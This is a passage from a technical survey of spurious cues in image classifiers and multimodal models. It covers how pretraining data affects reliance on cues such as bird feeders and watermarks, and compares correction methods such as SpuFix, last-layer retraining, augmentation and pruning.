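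| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |

When ViT-B is first trained on the larger dataset, it ranks the photograph without the object above the one with it in 8.3% of pairs, down from 15%. Small networks do not always benefit. The same change lowered the score of the small transformer DeiT3-S from 0.851 to 0.845.

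ImageNet-21k probably helps because it includes classes for several of the cues, such as bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Nothing in ImageNet-1k discourages a network from predicting "hummingbird" for any picture of a feeder. In ImageNet-21k, that prediction would be wrong for pictures labelled as feeders, so training would push the network to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds.

The extra classes also lower the probability of a wrong class when one of them fits the picture better. If a picture of an empty feeder gets a logit of 9 for "bird feeder", 6 for "hummingbird" and 3 for the best remaining class, softmax over these three gives "hummingbird" a probability of about 5%. Removing "bird feeder" from the list of classes raises that to about 95%, even though the network's features for the picture are the same. Some of the fall from 0.931 to 0.917 in ViT-B may therefore come from removing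 classes rather than from damage to its features.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k also brings back the old correlation, because the training images again show feeders only with hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues write that the score falls in this step for every network family they could check, including Swin transformers. But the Swin scores they report rise, from 0.808 to 0.877 for Swin-B and from 0.820 to 0.898 for Swin-L, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

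Separate labels cannot fully explain why larger datasets help. EfficientNet-B7 scores about 0.83 when trained on ImageNet-1k and 0.907 when training also includes pictures from JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. The second method, Noisy Student, uses an existing ImageNet classifier to label the extra pictures with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so no picture gets the label "bird feeder". The improvement may come from the greater variety of pictures, though Noisy Student also changes other parts of the training.

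The benchmark may exaggerate the gains. Neuhaus and colleagues selected its photographs based on the mistakes of four networks that seem to have trained only on ImageNet-1k, which gives any network trained differently an advantage. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, improves by 0.090 when it is first trained on the larger set. Its successor ConvNeXtV2-B, which was not used in the selection, improves by a smaller but still clear 0.059.

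### Pictures with captions

Pretraining on captioned web images gives, at best, results similar to pretraining on the far smaller ImageNet-21k. Neuhaus and colleagues tested CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. ViT-L/14 scored 0.912, close to the 0.914 of another ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.879, compared with 0.910 when pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

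Two billion pictures surely include many empty feeders and plain flags. But a caption such as "visitors in the garden this morning" doesn't specify whether the picture shows a feeder, a hummingbird or both, so it may help a model distinguish them less than a label would. The ImageNet-W tests also showed that models trained on captioned data still responded to the watermarks associated with cartons.

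Training on many more images gave uneven results. A ResNet-50 also trained on a billion Instagram images scored 0.850, no better than the 0.851 of an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNeXt-50 scored 0.857 with the extra images and 0.783 without them. The networks differ in training details as well as data, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of any single dataset.

Some spurious cues remain even when the larger dataset has the right labels. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and flagpoles, but a ViT-B trained on it still often confuses flags with flagpoles, probably because most pictures of flagpoles include a flag. The flag is therefore still useful evidence for "flagpole" even though it has its own class. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, the AUC for classes such as "flagpole", "pole", "bakery" and "wing" can be as low as 0.5. The puck is a different problem, because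 in some pictures it is too small to see, and more labels do not change that.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

*Multimodal language models* take a picture and a question and reply in text. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, they can answer that an object is absent. *SpurLens* reports how often five such models answered that an object was present, using the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. As in the alligator example, the researchers compared the 50 pictures that showed a cue most with the 50 that showed it least, but they did this both for pictures of the object and for pictures of other things. The table shows averages over classes, using the most influential cue for each class. Qwen3.5 dates from 2026 and the other models from 2024 or earlier.

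| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and falsely reported more objects when it was present. The differences were larger for Qwen3.5 than for the older Qwen2-VL, but the researchers warn against comparing models this way because each model has its own set of most influential cues.

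Choosing the strongest of up to 32 cues inflates the figures for absent objects too. Suppose a model wrongly reported the object in 2% of pictures, regardless of their content. A random set of 50 pictures would contain one such error on average, but the worst of 32 random sets would typically contain three or four (6 to 8%). GPT-4o-mini's 5.2% is therefore hard to interpret, but rates of 18% or more are hard to explain by chance. The researchers also compared their results with random rankings and report that the differences are statistically significant.

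The effect also appears outside ImageNet. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects with the cue and 67.6% without it. Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes and 83% of scenes in unusual places, such as a warehouse.

*DASH* (2025) searches for errors of this kind in ReLAION-5B, a vast set of web pictures. For each object, it uses either text queries from a language model or images generated to mislead the model being tested to find pictures in which that model reports the object but a separate detection program finds none. It then retrieves similar pictures, checks whether the model makes the same mistake on them, and groups the ones that mislead it. The method resembles Neuhaus and colleagues' search in OpenImages, but it covers far more objects because nobody has to inspect a classifier's features first. It also depends on the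 detection program being right that the object is absent.

*SpurLens* also describes a test in which researchers removed the object from Hard ImageNet pictures by dropping the patches that showed it before the rest went through the *vision encoder*, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of the pictures with the strongest cues and 37.2% of those with the weakest, compared with 6.6% for a completely black picture. The high rate even with weak cues suggests that incomplete pictures cause the model to make errors in general, so the 13-point difference is better evidence of reliance on the cue than the 50.2% itself.

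Naming each class's strongest cue in the prompt did not make Qwen2-VL less dependent on it. With the ordinary prompt, the model recognized 98.1% of the Hard ImageNet objects when the cue was present and 91.9% when it was absent. When the prompt named the cue, the figures were 97.0% and 88.9%, so the gap grew slightly, from 6.2 to 8.1 percentage points.

One explanation is that the vision encoder already mixes the object with its surroundings, so the language part cannot separate them. To check, the researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to the encoder's output for each Hard ImageNet class, without using the language part. Average accuracy was about 6 points lower on pictures with weak cues, similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL model.

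That result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers trained the linear classifiers on Hard ImageNet pictures, in which most objects have their usual surroundings. Even if an encoder represented a balance beam and a gymnast by separate numbers, a classifier trained on such pictures would probably use both. When the researchers varied the training pictures, they still found a difference for nearly all classes, but its size changed. At least part of the difference therefore came from the new classifiers and not from the encoder.

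## Ways to reduce a classifier's reliance on these cues

Which correction to use depends mainly on what the user knows about the cue beforehand. A user who has images of the cue can act on it directly, with little or no retraining. A user who knows only what kind of cue to expect can vary cues of that kind in the training images, and there is also a method for users who don't know what the cue is. Anders and colleagues' two corrections, A-ClArC and P-ClArC, are of the first type because both need images sorted by whether they show the cue.

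### Subtracting the cue from one class's logit

Neuhaus and colleagues turned their list of 322 spurious components into a correction called *SpuFix*, which needs no retraining. They had already split the logit of class $k$ into an average and a sum of contributions $\alpha_l(x)$, one per component. SpuFix subtracts the contributions of the spurious components, but only the positive ones:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

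where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components of the class. Suppose a picture has a logit of 12, and two spurious components contribute +4 and −1. SpuFix takes away the 4 and leaves the −1, so the logit becomes 8.

SpuFix measures each contribution relative to the average training image of the class, so it limits the cue's contribution to its level in an average image rather than erasing it. It also never raises a logit. A picture of an empty feeder loses some of its score for "hummingbird", but a picture of a hummingbird far from any feeder benefits only if the correction lowers the score of a rival class. The method therefore targets false positives and does little for objects that a classifier misses in unusual surroundings.

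The components come from one robust ResNet-50. To correct another network, Neuhaus and colleagues run the class's training images through both networks and look for a direction in the second network's weighted features, $\tilde\psi_k$, that varies together with $\alpha_l$. The direction with the largest covariance is

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s} \bigl(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\bigr)\,\alpha_l(x_s)$$

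scaled to length 1, where the sum runs over the training images of the class and the bar marks their average. If $\alpha_l$ is high for images with feeders, $b_l$ points from the average hummingbird image towards the ones with feeders, in the second network's own features. SpuFix then subtracts the positive contributions along this direction. Nobody has to inspect the second network.

The table gives the effect on accuracy and on the mean AUC for Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is perfect.

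| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

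SpuFix closes 36% of the gap between the robust network's score and a perfect one, 21% of the gap for VOLO-D5, 8% for the first ConvNeXt-L and about 2% for CLIP. The robust network's figure is inflated because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the benchmark's photographs by their values of $\alpha_l$, the same quantity that SpuFix reduces. The gain for VOLO-D5 is better evidence, since that network wasn't used to select the photographs. But the photographs show only cues on the list, and SpuFix doesn't address any others.

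SpuFix probably loses little accuracy because it changes only the logit of the affected class, whereas P-ClArC changes activations that feed every class.

### Leaving out the features that detect the cue

People who build a new classifier on a network's frozen features can leave out the features most sensitive to a spurious cue. Bykov and colleagues tried this with a DenseNet-161 and the Caltech-256 dataset. They ranked the network's penultimate-layer features by how well each one separates images with random Chinese characters from the same images without them, removed the highest-ranked features, and trained the new final layer on the rest.

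Leaving out 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to the characters. Leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy, so the remaining features must contain nearly all the information needed for the new task.

The method requires a way to add the cue to ordinary pictures, which is easy for lettering but hard for a mannequin head. The pictures for the new task don't need to contain the cue, so the method is well suited to the detectors in the previous section that remained after further training.

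Ranking features one at a time can miss a cue that is spread thinly over many of them. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for watermarks, a feature with an AUC of 0.6 shifts by about 0.36 standard deviations when the cue appears, too little to stand out in the ranking. A hundred such features, if independent, would together shift by 3.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99.

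### Retraining the last layer on unusual images

Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images already in ImageNet that show spurious cues only weakly, such as otters on land. For each of the 357 classes with a known spurious feature, they took the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity, meaning those that show the class's cues most weakly. Using these 35,700 images, just under 3% of the training set, they fine-tuned only the final layer of five networks and stopped as soon as the spurious gap, averaged over the classes, fell below 5%. Each image passes through the frozen layers once, so the procedure takes minutes on one graphics processor.

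The gap fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3. As a control, fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen images from each of the same classes did not close the gap, so the reduction came from the choice of images, not the extra training.

The gap can shrink, though, either because accuracy rises on images with weak cues or because it falls on images with strong ones. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the images with the strongest cues and rises from 70% to 77% on those with the weakest. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, but the average of the two accuracies drops from 80% to 78.5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the cue will be missing in use.

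The method may well backfire for some classes. In "car wheel", where the gap is negative, more pictures of bare wheels would not teach networks to recognize the wheel when the car is visible. The method also assumes that the frozen features already contain what the network needs to recognize an object without its cue. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work to support this assumption, but Salman and colleagues' experiment with age and sex suggests that it does not always hold.

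### Reducing one cue can strengthen another

*Augmentation* alters training pictures at random so that a cue stops predicting the label. It requires knowing the kind of cue, but not which pictures contain it. Li and colleagues tested three versions on ImageNet: adding watermarks, replacing backgrounds, and style transfer, which keeps a picture's shapes but changes its textures.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma: Shortcuts Come in Multiples Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others" mainly shows that a method which reduces reliance on one cue often increases reliance on another. The title refers to the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. The clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset built to test for this effect. Each picture shows an urban car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a pickup truck), pasted onto a street or a rural scene, with another object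 such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

The table shows how many percentage points a ResNet-50's accuracy changes when one or both cues mislead. "Balanced" means the method discards training pictures until the cue no longer predicts the type of car.

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
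|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Balanced by background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

CutMix pastes a piece of one training picture into another. People commonly use it to raise overall accuracy rather than to counter a particular cue, and here it tripled the drop in accuracy caused by misleading backgrounds.

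Balancing the training data by both cues works, but it lowers accuracy on the usual mix of pictures from 97.6% to 71.1%, probably because too little data remains. Both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the training pictures, so cutting every combination down to that size leaves about 1% of the dataset.

Li and colleagues leave a theory of the effect to later work, but the gradient formula in the previous section suggests one cause. When the background and the object both indicate the correct type of car, the network's predictions soon become confident, and the weights on both cues stop growing. Without a useful background, the predictions stay uncertain for longer, so training keeps increasing the weight on the object.

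The effect is harder to establish in ImageNet. Adding the watermark to carton images raises the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures by 52 points, compared with 40 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Li and colleagues suggest that repainting leaves the watermark visible or even makes it stand out. But the network trained on repainted pictures classifies only 60.1% of ordinary validation images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one, so its scores for similar classes may be closer together, and the watermark may change its predictions more easily. The watermark also lowers its overall accuracy less, by 17.3 points instead of 26.7.

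A fairer comparison keeps one ResNet-50 frozen and retrains only its final layer with each method. The baseline here is a 30-point gain on cartons, so these figures are not comparable with the previous ones. The last column is ImageNet-9's BG-gap, the extra accuracy lost when an object's new background comes from a random class rather than its own.

| Final layer trained on | Accuracy | Overall change with watermark | Change on cartons | BG-gap |
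|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | 5.2 |
| Added watermarks | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | 5.3 |
| Repainted textures | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | 5.7 |
| Replaced backgrounds | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | 3.8 |

Training with watermarks clearly reduces reliance on them, and the side effects are tiny by comparison. The rise from 30 to 36 on cartons is three pictures out of 50, and the added 0.1 points of background gap in the second row is about six of ImageNet-9's 4,050 test pictures. The differences in UrbanCars are much too large to be due to chance, so the dilemma is real, but these figures do not show that it is serious in ImageNet.

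### A separate final layer for each kind of cue

The *Last Layer Ensemble* in the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy. Combining all the augmentations in one final layer can fail because one may cancel the benefit of another. The ensemble therefore has four final layers trained on the same features, one each for ordinary, watermarked, repainted and background-swapped pictures. Another small classifier estimates which of these four kinds a new picture resembles, and the network averages the four layers' logits, weighted by those estimates.

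Suppose the ordinary layer gives a watermarked picture of a crate a "carton" logit of 13, the watermark layer gives it a "carton" logit of 9, and both give "crate" 10.5. Averaging the two layers equally gives "carton" 11, so the prediction is wrong. If the fifth classifier puts 80% of the weight on the watermark layer, "carton" gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 13 = 9.8, and the prediction is "crate".

This weighting makes a large difference. With plain averaging, the watermark still lowered the ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 17.8 points and raised its accuracy on cartons by 36. These changes were 6.7 and 18 points with a single final layer trained on all the alterations, and 6.2 and 10 with the full method. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, the full method cut the gain on cartons from 24 points to 6, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary pictures. For a ViT-L/16 pretrained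 the same way, the gain fell only from 22 to 12.

The user must list the kinds of cue in advance and have a program that imitates each one. The ensemble has no layer for mannequins, and the watermark tests do not show how it would perform on a different kind of mark.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Replacing backgrounds usually requires an outline of every object. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) have a person roughly outline the object in a few hundred images by marking the squares of a coarse grid that contain it, then train a second network to do the same for the rest of the training set. Another program fills the hole left where each object is cut out. While the classifier trains, the software resizes, shifts and rotates the objects and pastes them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes.

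Roder and Schweighofer tested background swapping with pretrained ResNet-50s on three datasets, none of them ImageNet. In the hardest Waterbirds test, the training set has no pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so the background always matches the bird. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst was 33.4% after ordinary training and 92.2% after background swapping, which used outlines for only 287 pictures. The best rival method reached 79.1% and needed exact outlines for the whole training set. On computer-generated vehicles, worst-case accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. The gains were smaller on the generated dog pictures of the Spawrious dataset, where the score on the hardest test rose from 51.3% to 64.3%.

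Standard heavy augmentation, including CutMix, worsened the Waterbirds result from 33.4% to 15.9%. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found on UrbanCars.

Cutting the bird out of the picture with too tight an outline does the most harm, because pieces of the bird stay in the background. A looser outline does little harm, and filling the hole with the picture's average colour works almost as well as filling it with realistic scenery.

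Swapping backgrounds will probably help less on ImageNet than on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds test pictures also show birds pasted onto scenes, so they resemble the altered training pictures. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-9, training on random backgrounds made a network much less accurate on unedited photographs. A watermark across a carton would also move with the carton to its new background, and a loose outline of a stole may include part of the mannequin's head.

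Users can also tell models that take instructions to ignore the background. With such an instruction, Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% in the worst case on Waterbirds, and Roder and Schweighofer report that it did much worse without it. In the *SpurLens* test, however, naming the cue did not help the older Qwen2-VL. The tests used different models and different tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

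### When nobody knows the cue

Some methods try to infer which training pictures lack the usual cue. One of them, JTT, trains a first network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Li and colleagues show that when there are two cues, JTT can reduce reliance on one and increase reliance on the other, depending on which cue the first network was using when its training stopped. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, the first network mostly followed the background, agreeing with it in 82.6% of validation pictures. JTT then reduced the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points, but raised the loss from misleading objects from 11.2 to 13.3. When the first network trained for two passes, the losses were 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects.

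*Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization*, by Linhardt and colleagues, does not require the user to guess what the cue is. It assumes that the user has a small set of pictures without the cue, and that the network classifies these correctly for acceptable reasons. Any part of the network that is not used to classify these pictures is then suspect, and the method weakens it.

In simplified form, the method chooses a new weight $w$ for a feature with activation $a$ by minimizing

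$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w - w_{\text{old}})^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the user's pictures. The first term keeps the network's behaviour on those pictures close to the original. The second makes every weight cost something, whether or not the pictures use it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}\, w_{\text{old}}$$

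With $\lambda = 1$, a feature whose squared activation averages 9 keeps 90% of its weight. A detector of Chinese characters that barely responds to clean pictures, with an average squared activation of 0.01, keeps about 1%. If a watermark later raises the detector's activation to 5, it has the same effect as an activation of about 0.05 would have had before its weight was reduced.

A single feature often responds to both genuine and spurious cues, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, prunes directions in feature space instead of individual features. It keeps the directions along which the clean pictures vary most and weakens the others.

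For the tests on ImageNet, Linhardt and colleagues removed watermarked carton pictures by hand and gave each method 700 clean pictures per class. They then pasted the watermark and a web address onto all the test pictures. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method at distinguishing cartons from crates and from packets, but retraining the whole network worked better for distinguishing cartons from envelopes. On "mountain bike", where the cue is a grey border, no method beat the uncorrected VGG-16 on bordered pictures. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the border had so little effect on the original model that correcting for it did more harm to useful features than good. Each test used only about 100 photographs, plus mirrored copies, so small differences between methods mean little.

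On photographs of skin lesions, however, retraining left accuracy on pictures with coloured patches practically unchanged. This fits the earlier argument that training hardly alters a detector that the training pictures do not activate. PCA-EGEM improved accuracy on the pictures with patches by more than 10 percentage points.

The user has to decide how strongly to prune without being able to measure the benefit. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean pictures by at most 5%, and suggest a limit of 1 to 5% as a rule of thumb. The clean pictures must not contain the spurious cue. A random sample of ImageNet's carton pictures would include many watermarks, so the watermark detector would appear useful and would not be pruned.

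Pruning can also remove clues that are legitimate but rare. After Linhardt and colleagues pruned a network that detects blond hair in portraits, it detected more of the blond men and blond tie-wearers, whom the original network had tended to miss. It detected fewer of the blond people in hats and in blurred pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the original network had relied on weaker clues.

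### Removing or relabelling the images

One could instead remove the cue from the training set and retrain. Neuhaus and colleagues considered discarding the affected images or giving them less weight, but rejected the idea because people would have to label the images of every affected class. Sorting each class by $\alpha_l$ would speed up the labeling, but they judged that it would still take too much manual work.

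Removing images that contain an artifact makes sense if the class can spare them. Few "mountain bike" images have the grey border, so removing them would do little harm. But removing every "carton" image with a watermark or web address would shrink that class by over two-fifths. It could also strengthen the link between Chinese characters and any other class that keeps its watermarked images, such as "broom" or "apron", so anyone cleaning the dataset would have to check every class. Removal works badly for cues that belong to the object's normal surroundings. Nearly all pictures of a puck include a rink or hockey players, so removing those pictures would leave hardly any.

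Relabelling helps when the label itself is the problem. Moayeri and colleagues suggest checking the images with the strongest spurious cues in classes with a negative gap, such as "car wheel", because these images often mainly show an object from another class. In some cases, software can also crop the image to the region that activates the class's core features, which keeps the wheel and removes most of the car.

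### When lower accuracy is a good sign

SpuFix lowered the robust ResNet-50's validation accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, a net loss of about 300 correctly classified images. Neuhaus and colleagues call this "rather positive". In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the crop often removes the object, so a network that no longer relies on the gymnast or the rink will fail on those images, and the benchmark counts these failures as errors.

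A fall in accuracy after a correction can mean that the correction destroyed something useful, as P-ClArC did in the skin-lesion networks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a method called EIIL lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 71.6% and also increased the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points.

The simplest way to tell whether a loss of accuracy is harmless or a sign of overcorrection is to look at the newly misclassified images. If the object is missing or too small to see, the old answer depended on the surroundings and the loss is harmless. If a puck is plainly visible on the ice and the corrected network no longer recognizes it, the correction has gone too far.
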